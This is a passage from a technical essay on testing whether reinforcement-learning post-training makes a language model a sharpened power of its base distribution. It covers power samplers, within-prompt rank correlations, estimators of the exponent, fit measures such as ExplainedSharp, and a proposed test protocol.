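Similar accuracy is weaker evidence still, since different distributions, even two powers of the same model, can have the same accuracy. Xiao and colleagues show that accuracy can rise and then fall as the exponent increases, which happens when correct responses score higher on average than wrong ones but the most likely response is wrong. Suppose that a wrong response has probability 0.30, the only correct one has 0.28, and 42 other wrong responses have 0.01 each. Accuracy is 28% at an exponent of 1, about 43% at 4, and back to 28% near 14. The errors are spread over 43 responses at an exponent of 1, but almost all of them are the same response near 14.

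Karan and Du's other results show that a match on one benchmark can be misleading. For Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, the power sampler scored 36.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the GRPO model scored 35.9%. On the HumanEval programming problems, the sampler scored 73.2% and the GRPO model scored 13.4%. If the GRPO model were the fourth power of its base on every prompt, and the sampler were accurate, their scores would match on both benchmarks.

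MATH500 is also an unusually favourable benchmark for finding a match. Zenn and Geiping drew 32 responses per prompt at low temperature on six benchmarks. MATH500 was the only one where likelihood and correctness were positively correlated within a prompt, on average. On the others, the correlations were scattered around zero. A method that just finds likely responses will therefore tend to do better on MATH500, whether or not it resembles reinforcement learning.

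### Samplers that miss their target

Another problem with using power samples as a benchmark is that they may not come from the power distribution. Karan and Du's method starts with a draft, rewrites it from a random point, and accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that depends on how likely the two versions are. Given enough steps, it would sample from the power distribution. Karan and Du found that accuracy stopped improving after about 10 steps per block of text, but stable accuracy doesn't show that the distribution has converged.

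Talwar and colleagues ran this kind of sampler for 400 steps and compared it with a hill climber, a simpler procedure that follows the likelihoods without correcting for how the rewrites were proposed. As α increased, the sampler behaved more like the hill climber. It accepted rewrites almost entirely because they were likelier, then got stuck.

A second sampler, Power-SMC, did no better. It extends many partial responses in parallel and periodically resamples them, copying those with large weights and dropping the rest. With 64 responses and α = 4, the effective number fell to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling step, and the final responses had only 6 distinct beginnings among them. On one MATH500 problem, the scores of its samples barely changed as α went from 1.5 to 4. Under a true power, the mean score would rise with α at a rate equal to the variance of the scores, so the nearly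 constant scores suggest that the samples don't follow the target distribution.

Talwar and colleagues then tried to reproduce the accuracy gains without trying to sample from a power distribution. Their baseline generates 16 responses in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and duplicates them. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B-Base, it scored 70.0%, against 70.6% for Power-SMC. With the instruction-tuned version, both scored 76.9%. The gains seem to come from picking likely text, so a sampler's success is weak evidence that GRPO learned a power distribution. This also weakens the comparison of spreads in the previous table, since the true fourth power might be much more concentrated than Karan and Du's samples.

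To get closer to the power distribution, Talwar and colleagues trained models with the log-likelihood reward described earlier. A trained model has explicit probabilities, so they could track its divergence from the power distribution during training, up to a constant. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base log-likelihoods of its responses did rise with α, and accuracy on MATH500 went from 73.1% to 78.4%. They reported no accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Base because it collapsed into short responses.

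### Why powers prefer short responses

An exact power of the base distribution can produce this collapse. Zenn and Geiping give a general version of the identity for the mean, in which the average of any feature of the responses changes with α at a rate equal to that feature's covariance with base log-likelihood. When longer responses have lower total log-likelihoods, as they usually do, the covariance for length is negative, so average length falls as α increases.

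The effect can be drastic because the power applies to each complete response separately. Suppose that, halfway through a solution, the base model has a one-in-a-million chance of stopping and otherwise continues in one of 10²⁰ equally likely ways. Ordinary sampling almost always continues. With an exponent of 2, stopping has a weight of (10⁻⁶)² = 10⁻¹². Each continuation has a weight of (10⁻²⁰)² = 10⁻⁴⁰, so all of them together have a weight of 10⁻²⁰, and stopping is 100 million times as likely as continuing. The two would be equally likely if the original chance of stopping were 10⁻¹⁰.

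A model can avoid this collapse if stopping early is extremely improbable or if its continuations are few and predictable. Talwar and colleagues suggest that chat tuning gave the instruction-tuned models a strong enough prior over response length to avoid it. The same exponent may therefore collapse a pretrained model but not the instruction-tuned model made from it.

By contrast, reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning tend to produce longer responses. Karan and Du describe long-form reasoning as a defining characteristic of such training, and in their MATH500 comparison GRPO increased the mean length from 600 to 671 tokens. Their power samples were also longer, averaging 679 tokens, which is another reason to doubt that the sampler reached its target.

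Longer responses don't rule out a power by themselves, because on some prompts the base model's short responses may be malformed and improbable, so that length and likelihood rise together. But an exponent above 1 must raise the mean total score on each prompt, whatever happens to length. If that mean falls, the tuned model is not a sharpened power of its base on that prompt. When a response grows from 600 to 671 tokens, the average loss per token must fall by more than about 11% for the total score to rise. When it grows fivefold, the loss per token must fall by more than 80%. A long chain of reasoning with checks and restarts could easily have a lower perplexity than the base model's short answers and still have a lower total score.

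## Comparing how the two models rank the same responses

To tell whether training changed the order of particular responses, we need both models' probabilities for those responses. If the tuned model is a power of its base, with a positive exponent, both models rank the responses to each prompt in exactly the same order.

### Two measures of agreement

To compute Spearman's rank correlation, sort n responses to one prompt by their likelihood under each model, and let d be the difference between a response's two positions. If there are no ties,

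ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)).

Kendall's rank correlation counts pairs of responses instead. If the models agree on the order of C pairs and disagree on D,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Both measures are 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Kendall's is easier to interpret, because (1 − τ)/2 is the share of pairs that changed order. In the earlier four-response example, where ρ was 0.8, one of the six pairs changed order, so τ is 0.67.

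Both measures equal exactly 1 whether the exponent α is 1.1 or 10, so neither can estimate α. They can only provide evidence that the post-trained model is not a power of the base model, by showing that the two models reliably rank some responses in opposite orders.

It also helps to record which pairs of responses the two models rank in opposite orders. A pure correctness tilt can only move correct responses past wrong ones, so τ over only the correct responses should still be 1. A reversal between two correct responses is inconsistent with both the tilt and the power.

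### Why pooling prompts misleads

Long responses have low likelihoods under both models, and hard prompts tend to lower both models' likelihoods too. A correlation over all prompts at once therefore mostly measures differences between prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for a short sum and another for a long proof, and each has three responses:

| Prompt | Response | Base log-probability | Tuned log-probability |
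|---|---|---|---|
| Short sum | A | −10 | −13 |
| Short sum | B | −12 | −11 |
| Short sum | C | −14 | −9 |
| Long proof | D | −200 | −203 |
| Long proof | E | −202 | −201 |
| Long proof | F | −204 | −199 |

Training has reversed the order within each prompt, so both rank correlations are −1. Yet the ordinary correlation between the two columns of log-probabilities is 0.999. The pooled Spearman correlation is 0.54 with these two prompts, but it would be 0.98 with ten prompts of this kind and 0.9998 with a hundred, as long as their ranges didn't overlap. Researchers should therefore compute the correlation within each prompt before averaging. Zenn and Geiping found a similar discrepancy in post-trained models, where the correlations between likelihood and correctness were mostly positive across prompts but inconsistent within them.

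Length can inflate the correlation within a prompt too, since a 1,500-token response will usually rank below a 300-token one under both models. Per-token averages don't solve this, because a power preserves the order of total log-probabilities but not necessarily the order of averages. For example, a 100-token response with a base log-probability of −50 averages −0.50 per token, and a 200-token response at −98 averages −0.49, so the longer one ranks higher. With an exponent of 2 and a log Z of −40, their tuned totals are −60 and −156, or −0.60 and −0.78 per token, so the shorter one now ranks higher even though the tuned model is an exact power of the base. Comparing the totals of responses of similar length is better, since a power must preserve the order of those pairs as well.

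### Which responses to rank, and how much noise to expect

If the tuned model's distribution were an exact power of the base model's, the correlation between their rankings would be 1 on any set of responses. Otherwise, the correlation depends on which responses are ranked. Samples from the base model may miss responses that were rare before training made them more likely. Samples from the tuned model may be near copies of each other, which leaves little to rank. Mixing the two sets tends to exaggerate disagreement, because each model on average gives its own samples a higher log-probability than the other model does. A study should therefore report the correlation for each set separately.

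Some reversals will be noise. Talwar and colleagues report that two scoring programs can disagree by up to 0.15 nats per token. If the errors were independent and typically that large, they would add up to about 4 nats over 600 tokens, so a reversal between responses 2 nats apart would mean little. Many pairs are much further apart, since Talwar and colleagues report that even the blocks of text compared by a power sampler differ by tens of nats. Scoring the same responses under the base model with two different programs would show how high the correlation can go when the model hasn't changed.

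Training is also random, so two runs that differ only in their seed will rank responses somewhat differently. Suppose each run's log-probabilities are the same linear function of the base model's, plus independent noise of equal size. If the two tuned models' log-probabilities correlate at 0.81, each should correlate with the base model's at √0.81, or 0.90. Noise alone would then explain a measured correlation of 0.90 with the base model, although neither tuned model would be an exact power of it. If the two runs instead correlated at 0.98, each should correlate with the base model at about 0.99. A measured correlation of 0.90 would then suggest that training reorders some responses the same way in every run.

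The correlation between the two models' log-probabilities can be close to 1 even when training changes the probabilities of individual responses a lot. Suppose the base log-probabilities for a prompt have a standard deviation of 15 nats, and training adds an unrelated change with a standard deviation of 5 nats. The correlation is then 0.95, but a 5-nat change multiplies or divides a response's probability by about 150.

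### The closest published tests

No published study appears to report the direct test, a within-prompt rank correlation for free-text responses before and after training. The closest substitute comes from product recommendation. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict a user's next item by generating a three-token code. There were few enough possible responses that they could score every item in the catalogue before and after GRPO. Their base model was a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint.

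Hit@K is the share of users whose actual next item is among the model's top K. It depends only on ranks, so raising the base distribution to a positive power can't change it. On a dataset of office products with 3,459 items, GRPO training raised hit@10 from 16.0% to 16.4% but lowered hit@500 from 52.8% to 47.7%. The fall in hit@500 was significant in each of three runs with different seeds. Items that ranked between 11th and 50th before training had a median rank of 26 then and 44 afterward. Average entropy fell from 6.0 to 3.1 nats, so GRPO made the distribution much sharper as well as reordering it.

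The KL-penalised objective doesn't explain the loss either. Chen, Yang and colleagues prove that its exact optimum can't lower the expected hit rate at any K, because it reorders two items only when the one moving up is truly more probable. They trace the loss to GRPO's penalties on sampled items other than the recorded one. Training without these penalties removed both the loss and the gain at the top, while training with only the penalties lowered hit@500 by 19 to 21 points.

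This is strong evidence that the post-trained model is not a power of its base distribution in that setting. Mathematics may differ, because a shopper could reasonably have bought many of the penalised items, while a wrong answer to a sum is never acceptable. The study also tracked only one item's rank per user, not the order of the whole catalogue.

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), Chen, Malladi and colleagues studied chat training by comparing how a model ranked two complete responses to the same prompt before and after training. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. At the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that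 the starting model ranked in the wrong order.

Most of those pairs kept their order, as they would if the trained model were a power of the starting model, but the size of the gaps explains this more simply. Let c be the starting model's log-probability for the rejected response minus that for the preferred one. DPO's loss on a pair is −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function and Δ is how far training has moved the log-ratio toward the preferred response. The order changes only when Δ exceeds c. With β = 0.1 and c = 30 nats, the loss on the pair must fall from 0.69 to below 0.05 before the order changes, and training usually stops long before that.

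A fully optimised model would reverse many more pairs. If 75% of raters prefer a response and β is 0.1, the optimum multiplies its odds against the other response by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which is enough to overcome a gap of about 11 nats. Chen, Malladi and colleagues calculated that perfectly trained Llama 2 7B Chat would rank the preferred response first in 99% of pairs on one dataset, as a median over a range of β values. The actual figure was 40% by total likelihood and 53% by per-token likelihood. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) likewise proves, for its own objective, that when β is small enough, the preference data determines the order instead of the starting model. The preserved order therefore looks more like a result of unfinished training than of a change of exponent.

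### GRPO's preference for responses already ranked high

In *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), He, Fried and Welleck studied which correct responses GRPO makes more likely. Their base model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. During training, the model made 32 attempts at each theorem. For the first 800 theorems, the researchers sorted each group of attempts by likelihood under the base model and calculated how often GRPO had raised the probability of a correct proof at each rank. They did not average the probability ratios because these had extreme outliers.

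GRPO usually made correct proofs more likely if they already ranked high, but almost never if they ranked lowest. He et al. call this rank bias. The pattern fits a power above 1 better than a pure correctness tilt, which would have made every correct proof more likely. But the measure records only whether a proof's probability rose, so it doesn't show whether the proofs kept their order.

Length could also contribute, since low-ranked proofs are probably longer on average. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same bias appeared in a toy problem where a small network chose one of 128 actions, so length could have no effect. The GRPO objective itself doesn't favour likely responses, and He and colleagues suspect that the optimiser causes the bias.

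To counteract the bias, they reduced the reward for likelier correct proofs. With k = 0 for the likeliest attempt in a group of G, a correct proof earned

r = 1 − 0.25 (G − k)/G,

and a wrong one still earned nothing. In a group of 32, the reward ran from 0.75 for the likeliest attempt to 0.99 for the least likely. Combined with two passes over each batch and a stronger KL penalty, this change reversed the pattern, and training now raised unlikely correct proofs more often than likely ones. The model solved 8,065 of the 9,600 training problems during the run, compared with 7,860 under ordinary GRPO and 7,707 without training. Single-attempt accuracy on held-out problems was slightly lower.

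The stronger KL penalty alone didn't lift the low-ranked proofs. Combining it with two passes per batch, while keeping the ordinary reward, raised the number solved to 8,008. The first pass can push likely proofs to the limit GRPO sets on each update, so the second pass mainly affects the others. How much GRPO sharpens the distribution therefore depends on training details, even with the same base model and proof checker.

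*CoRPO* (2025) identifies another cause of early concentration. When rewards have several grades, GRPO can reinforce a failed response because it scored above its group's average. But rank bias isn't universal. Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on hard chess puzzles increased the probability of correct moves that had been nearly absent before training.

### Token ranks in chat-tuned models

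Most rank comparisons for chat models concern single tokens. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely next token. At each position, they looked up the pretrained model's rank for the chat model's token, given the same preceding text. They called a token unshifted if the pretrained model ranked it first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower. On average, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted, and 92.2% were in the pretrained model's top three. Two other pairs of chat and pretrained models also had few shifted tokens, and these were mostly stylistic words such as "However".

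Lin and colleagues took this as evidence that alignment tuning is superficial, but it is much weaker evidence that the chat model is a power of its base distribution. The preceding text almost determines many tokens, so two good language models would often agree even if neither came from the other. The method also examines only text that the chat model chose, and each comparison is conditioned on the chat model's earlier tokens.

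The post-trained model can also have a different most likely next token from the base model and still be a power of its distribution. Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 0.6, split evenly over ten possible endings, and another token 0.4, with a single ending. Squaring the probability of each complete response gives the first token a total weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 and the second 0.4² = 0.16. The second token is now more likely, even though the ranking of complete responses hasn't changed.

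Later studies used similar counts to compare training methods. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), 78.9% of tokens were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 95.1% and 0.2% after GRPO. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also found smaller rank changes after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, on both reasoning and other tasks. These results suggest that supervised fine-tuning may account for much of the reordering in chat models.

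*Sparse but Critical* (Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) looked only at positions where reinforcement learning had substantially changed the next-token distribution of Qwen2.5-32B. The tuned model's top token was also the base model's top token at about 30% of these positions, and was among the base model's top three at more than 80%. Training therefore usually changed the top token at these positions, but mostly to one the base model had ranked second or third.

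A small number of such changes can have a large effect on accuracy. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated solutions to 120 competition problems with Qwen3-4B-Base, but substituted the GRPO-trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. In a control, they kept the trained model's usual opening word but otherwise inserted the base model's top token at the points of disagreement, and accuracy reached only 14.7%. Using the base model's top tokens gave part of the gain, but much of the rest depended on choosing tokens that the base model ranked lower.

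For chat models, the result that best fits sharpening concerns one-word answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) identified the most common answers from 105 models to each of 96 prompts, then checked how several pretrained models ranked about six leading candidates per prompt. The pretrained models ranked the most common answer first for 56% to 68% of prompts, against 17% by chance. OLMo 3.1 32B ranked it first for 68% of prompts both before and after supervised fine-tuning, while that answer's share of the candidates' total probability rose from 0.44 to 0.58. An exponent above 1 could leave the ranking unchanged and raise the probability in this way. But the percentage could also stay the same if the answer gained first place on some prompts and lost it on equally many others, and it doesn't show whether the remaining candidates kept their order.

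## Estimating the exponent and the quality of the fit

We can't estimate the exponent α from rankings alone, because it depends on how much the gaps in log-probability between responses grew or shrank. Researchers have estimated it by regression, by minimising a KL divergence, and by comparing next-token probabilities. These methods work if the tuned model is a power of its base, but they return a number even if it isn't, so an estimate of α means little without a measure of how well the power fits.

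### Regression within each prompt

Write ℓ for a response's log-probability under the base model and t for its log-probability under the tuned model. The power form says that t = αℓ − log Z(x). For each prompt, subtract the average ℓ over the scored responses from every ℓ, and do the same for t, which removes the normaliser. If ℓ̃ and t̃ are the centred values, the least-squares slope is

α̂ = Σ ℓ̃ t̃ / Σ ℓ̃².

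The sums can be taken over one prompt to estimate its exponent, or over all prompts to estimate a shared one. An ordinary regression with a separate intercept for each prompt gives exactly the same shared exponent.

This estimator needs both models' total log-probabilities for the same responses. In the earlier example, training moved three responses from probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.80, 0.11 and 0.09. The slope is 2.4, although the trained distribution isn't a power of the base distribution.

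In their chess study, Shen and colleagues applied this regression to every legal move in a position, so they didn't have to choose which responses to include.

### Minimising the KL divergence

The second estimator chooses the power of the base model that is closest to the tuned model. With p_α for the base distribution raised to α and rescaled, and q for the tuned model, the divergence for one prompt is

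KL(q ‖ p_α) = Σ q(y) log q(y) − α Σ q(y) ℓ(y) + log Z(α).

The first term doesn't depend on α. Recall that the derivative of log Z(α) is m(α), the mean base log-likelihood under p_α, so the derivative of the whole expression is

m(α) − Σ q(y) ℓ(y).

Setting this to zero shows that the power distribution and the tuned model have the same mean base log-likelihood at the best α. The second derivative is the variance of ℓ under p_α, so there is only one minimum unless all responses are equally likely. In the three-response example, the tuned model's mean is −0.832, and the power distribution has the same mean at α = 2.9. When many prompts share one α, the fit matches the average of these means over prompts, so the power distribution's mean can be too high on some prompts and too low on others.

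As in the earlier scoring test, we can estimate the mean to be matched from a sample of the tuned model's responses. Computing m(α) is harder because it requires either the normaliser or samples from the power distribution. Chess positions and multiple-choice questions have few enough outcomes that we can sum over all of them, but free text has too many.

In principle, Z(α) can be estimated without the full sum by averaging exp((α − 1)ℓ) over samples from the base model, but a few very likely responses dominate this average. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that such estimates need roughly exp(D) samples, where D is the KL divergence of the target distribution from the sampling distribution. If a prompt's log-likelihoods are roughly normal with variance V, then D = (α − 1)²V/2. With a standard deviation of 15 nats, the estimate needs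 about 3 samples at α = 1.1, about 25,000 at α = 1.3, and more than a trillion at α = 1.5.

Too few samples push the estimate of α upward. Suppose the base responses average −150 nats and we draw 64 of them. The most likely one will typically score about −115, and no reweighting of the 64 can raise their mean above that. A true exponent of 1.3 would give a mean of about −82, so the fit would keep raising α without reaching that mean.

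Particle samplers, such as the Power-SMC sampler described earlier, reduce the problem. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) shows how to estimate Z(α) from the weights these samplers already compute, without further calls to the model. The weights can still become very uneven, because even with the best choice of next-token probabilities, responses that pass through uncertain positions lose weight relative to responses that don't (*Power-SMC*, 2026). A worse choice makes the weights much more uneven. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues targeted an exponent of 4 but drew candidates at temperature 1, the candidates' log-weights drifted about 37 nats apart within 64 tokens, and one of the 16 candidates carried practically all the weight. Lowering the temperature to 1/4 kept the effective number of candidates at 39% to 64% of the total.

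If we have both models' probabilities, we can avoid computing the full normaliser by using a fixed list of responses. The power form also holds within any such list, once we rescale each model's probabilities to add up to one over the list. We can then fit α by minimising the KL divergence on the list, where Z is a short sum. The result describes only those responses, as a regression on them would.

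### Flattening the tuned model instead

The closest thing to a fitted exponent for chat-tuned models comes from research on calibration. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) flattens chat models' answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions with a temperature τ, chosen to minimise the KL divergence from the pretrained model's probabilities to the flattened ones. If the chat model were an exact power of the pretrained one, τ would equal the exponent α.

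The fit goes wrong when the two models prefer different answers. For one question, the best τ is infinite whenever the average of the chat model's log-probabilities, weighted by the pretrained model's probabilities, is no higher than their plain average over the options. Luo and colleagues state a simpler condition, that the pretrained model gives the chat model's top answer a probability below 1/k, where k is the number of options. This condition guarantees an infinite τ only when there are two options. For example, if the pretrained probabilities are 0.2, 0.7, 0.05 and 0.05 and the chat model's are 0.5, 0.45, 0.04 and 0.01, the best τ is about 1.5. Their experiments still show the problem clearly, since τ for Yi-1.5-9B-Chat kept climbing to a very high value when they fitted it using only questions on which the models disagreed.

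To address this, they fit τ only on questions where both models chose the same answer. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, this reduced the average calibration error from 23.7% to 8.6%. *SupportCal* (2026) instead keeps the disagreements but gives them graded weights. Both approaches make sense for calibration, but a disagreement about the top answer is direct evidence against the power form, so leaving those questions out when testing it would make a power seem to fit better than it does.

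### The slope over next tokens

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues avoid whole responses altogether. A context is a prompt plus the text generated so far. In each context c, they take the 200 next tokens that the base model considers likeliest, and regress the tuned log-probabilities on the base ones. Each token's weight w is its base probability. Writing u and v for the base and tuned log-probabilities, and ū and v̄ for their weighted means, the slope is

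a(c) = Σ w (u − ū)(v − v̄) / Σ w (u − ū)².

The reported estimate is the median slope over contexts. The intercept absorbs the normaliser, so the method needs only a shared vocabulary and one pass of each model over the same text. It uses by far the least compute of the three methods. But it measures how much training sharpened next-token distributions, which generally isn't the exponent for whole responses.

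The slope also depends on the text used to measure it. One trained model had a slope of 1.2 on text written by its starting model and 2.0 on text it wrote itself.

### Measuring the quality of the fit

R-squared for the centred regression is

R² = 1 − Σ (t̃ − α̂ℓ̃)² / Σ t̃².

Most of the variation in the tuned log-probabilities was usually there before training, so R² can be high even when the power form explains none of what training did. In the earlier example, training added unrelated 5-nat changes to base log-probabilities with a standard deviation of 15 nats, and the fit still has a slope of 1 and an R² of 0.90.

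Shen and colleagues therefore defined a score that compares the fitted power with the unchanged base model. They call it ExplainedSharp:

ExplainedSharp = 1 − Σ D(q, p_α\*) / Σ D(q, p).

The sums run over chess positions, α\* is the exponent from the KL fit, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the two distributions' KL divergences from their average. D is zero for identical distributions and never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), so a few extreme positions can't dominate the sum.

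A score of 1 means the fitted power reproduces the tuned model exactly. A score of 0 means it is no closer to the tuned model than the base model is. A negative score means it is further away than the base model, which can happen because the fit minimises KL and the score uses a different divergence. If the score also used KL, it could not fall below zero as long as the fit could choose α = 1.

The two measures can differ widely. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning in the chess study, the regression had an R² of 0.68 and a slope of 0.99, but ExplainedSharp was only 0.03.

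ExplainedSharp has limits of its own. When training has barely changed the model, both sums are close to zero and their ratio is unstable. For long responses, the divergences may both be close to ln 2, since the two models can differ by tens of nats on a typical response. The score would then stay near zero even if the power accounted for much of the change. A similar score in log-probabilities avoids this and doesn't need the normaliser:

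G = 1 − Σ (t̃ − α̂ℓ̃)² / Σ (t̃ − ℓ̃)².

The denominator is the total change from training, and the numerator is the part left over after the fit. G is 0 in the example where R² was 0.90.

The table below applies the estimators to three small cases. The reverse KL fit is the one that flattens the tuned model. The last row is the earlier four-response example in which A and C are correct.

| Change from base to tuned | Regression | Regression weighted by base probability | KL fit | Reverse KL fit | R² | ExplainedSharp |
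|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact power, α = 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 to 0.80, 0.11, 0.09 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Correctness tilt | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Disagreement between estimators is evidence that a model is not a power of its base. It is clearest for the tilt, where one KL fit gives almost twice the exponent of the other. The tilt moves a correct response above a wrong one in probability, and this kind of reversal tends to lower the exponent from the ordinary KL fit and raise the one from the reverse fit. ExplainedSharp also shows much more clearly than R² that the tilt is not a power. But the model in the middle row scores well on both measures without being a power, so a high score shows only that a power is a good approximation.

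### What can bias the estimates

**Rare outcomes.** The unweighted regression counts every response equally. In a chess position, both models give most legal moves very low probability, so the slope mostly describes how training changed the probabilities of bad moves. The KL fit gives more weight to moves with high probability under the tuned model. This difference in weighting may be one reason why the KL fit gave a shared exponent of 1.35 at the last checkpoint of the chess run, while the regression gave 1.13.

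Weighting by base probability has the opposite weakness. Suppose training raises a token's probability from one in a million to 50% and halves every other token's probability. That token has almost no weight in the regression, and the differences between the other tokens' log probabilities haven't changed, so the slope stays very close to 1. This matters for chat-tuned models because tuning may make them use end-of-turn markers and openings that the pretrained model rarely produced.

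If all the responses come from a model trained on correctness, nearly all of them may be correct. A pure correctness tilt would then give a perfect line with a slope of 1, because the incorrect responses, which lost probability, are missing.

Adding responses from the base model solves that problem but can bias the slope. Each model tends to assign its own samples a higher probability than the other model does, so the two sets sit at different heights on the plot. Suppose the true slope is 1.1, the base log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 15 nats, and training also makes unrelated, normally distributed changes with a standard deviation of 5 nats. With equal numbers of responses from each model, the slope over the combined set is about 1.5. Centring each set separately brings it back to 1.1. The two intercepts should be equal under an exact power, but in this example they differ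 by 25 nats.

The slope is hard to estimate when the responses to a prompt have similar base log-probabilities. Suppose there are 16 responses, and training adds changes that are unrelated to the base values and have a standard deviation of 5 nats. The standard error of the slope is then about 0.08 if the base values have a standard deviation of 15 nats, but 0.4 if it is 3. For a true slope of 1, R² also drops from 0.90 to 0.26, even though training disturbed the responses by the same amount. R² values from different prompts or datasets are therefore hard to compare.

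**One exponent for varied prompts.** A shared regression slope is an average of the slopes for individual prompts, weighted by the total squared variation in each prompt's base log-probabilities. If one prompt has an exponent of 1.1 and its base log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 15 nats, and another has an exponent of 2 and a standard deviation of 3 nats, the second barely affects the shared slope, which is 1.13 with equal numbers of responses. A shared slope could therefore hide strong sharpening on short chat replies when the data also include long mathematical solutions.

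Fitting one curve to varied prompts can even raise the estimated slope from below 1 to above 1. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, studied how RLVR changed the success rate on each problem, using the log-odds log[s/(1 − s)] of each success rate s. A single curve for all problems had a slope of 1.24 for DeepScaleR-1.5B, 1.81 for ProRL-1.5B and 2.08 for one of Yang's own GRPO runs. This looked like sharpening, with easy problems becoming easier and the hardest ones harder. When Yang let problems with the same initial success rate respond differently, the slopes fell to 0.96, 0.84 and 0.85. In the two public models, the base model had solved about 3% of the problems at least once but the trained model never had, and these problems had made the single curve steeper.

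Yang's slope does not estimate α, because the same exponent can raise the success rate on one problem and lower it on another that was equally hard for the base model, depending on how the base model's probability is spread over the wrong responses. Suppose the base model gives the only correct response a probability of 0.3. With an exponent of 2, success falls to 16% if a single wrong response has the other 0.7, but rises to 56% if seven wrong responses have 0.1 each.

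Sampling noise can also make prompts look more varied than they are. Yang checked for this by splitting the attempts at each problem in half. The base model had solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. ProRL solved the first problem in 53 of 64 attempts in one half and 52 of 64 in the other, and never solved the second problem. We can do the same check for exponents by estimating each prompt's α separately from two halves of its responses. The covariance between the two sets of estimates across prompts shows how much α really varies.

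**Noise in the base scores.** Random error in the tuned scores makes the slope less precise but doesn't shift it on average. Error in the base scores shrinks the slope toward zero, multiplying it by V/(V + N), where V is the variance of the true base scores and N is the variance of the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 nats, as in the earlier 600-token example, and the true base scores have a standard deviation of 15 nats, a slope of 1.1 becomes 1.03. If the true scores have a standard deviation of only 3 nats, the slope becomes 0.4, which looks like strong flattening.

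The chess scores have a larger source of noise. A move's probability is an average over all the reasoning the model might write first, and Shen and colleagues estimated it from 128 samples of that reasoning. If only one sample in 128 leads the model to favour a move, another set of 128 would contain no such sample more than a third of the time. The log-probabilities of rare moves are therefore unreliable, but the unweighted regression counts them as much as any others. This noise may have lowered both the slopes and the R² values.

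If we have two independent estimates of each base score, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, we can correct the slope by computing Σ ℓ̃₁t̃ / Σ ℓ̃₁ℓ̃₂. The noise in the two estimates is uncorrelated, so on average it adds nothing to the denominator.

### Testing the next-token estimator

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested their estimator on artificial next-token scores where they knew the right answer. For exponents of 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4, it was correct to four decimal places. With a true exponent of 2 and noise added to the sharpened model, it gave 1.998. For a model unrelated to the base, it gave −0.008.

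These results show that the estimator recovers an exponent when there is one, but not that it can recognise a change that isn't a power. The noise was in the tuned model, where it does little harm, rather than in the base model. The unrelated model is also an easy control. Two separately trained language models would be a more demanding one, since their slope would probably be well above zero.

The estimator fails where the base model is nearly certain of the next token. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the base model's average entropy along the trained models' own answers was only 0.096 to 0.138 nats. The slopes all fell between 1.11 and 1.25 and did not separate models trained in different ways. They did separate the models in experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the entropy was mostly between 0.22 and 0.30 nats.

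Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues explain that the slope is a covariance divided by the variance of the base log-probabilities. That variance approaches zero as the base model puts nearly all its probability on one token, so the slope becomes mostly noise. Training may also have little effect in such contexts. If the base model gives one token a probability of 0.9999 and another 0.0001, an exponent of 2 would reduce the second to about one in 100 million. But training would sample that token only about once in 10,000 visits, so there would rarely be a reason to change its probability. When most contexts are like this, the median slope describes contexts where there was almost nothing for training to change. Reporting slopes separately for low-entropy and high-entropy contexts would make this visible.

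### A protocol

The following test works for any pair of models whose token probabilities are available, including a chat-tuned model and its pretrained base.

1. Choose several hundred prompts or more, and sample about 16 responses to each from both models at temperature 1, without truncation. Given a choice, add prompts before adding responses. In Yang's simulations of a test for a late loss in pass@k, about a million generations detected the loss 88% of the time with 4,000 problems, but only 49% of the time with 1,000.
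2. Score every response under both models, using total log-probabilities that include the end-of-text token. Score the base model a second time with a different program to measure the noise.
3. Centre the scores within each prompt, separately for the responses from each model, and estimate a slope for each prompt. Report the median and the spread as well as the shared slope, and check whether the two sets of responses have the same intercept.
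4. Fit the slopes on half of the responses and compute R² and G on the other half, so that an exponent can't score well just by fitting noise. Repeat the regression with correctness and length as extra variables.
5. On multiple-choice questions, compute the KL fit in both directions and ExplainedSharp, and keep the questions on which the models prefer different answers.
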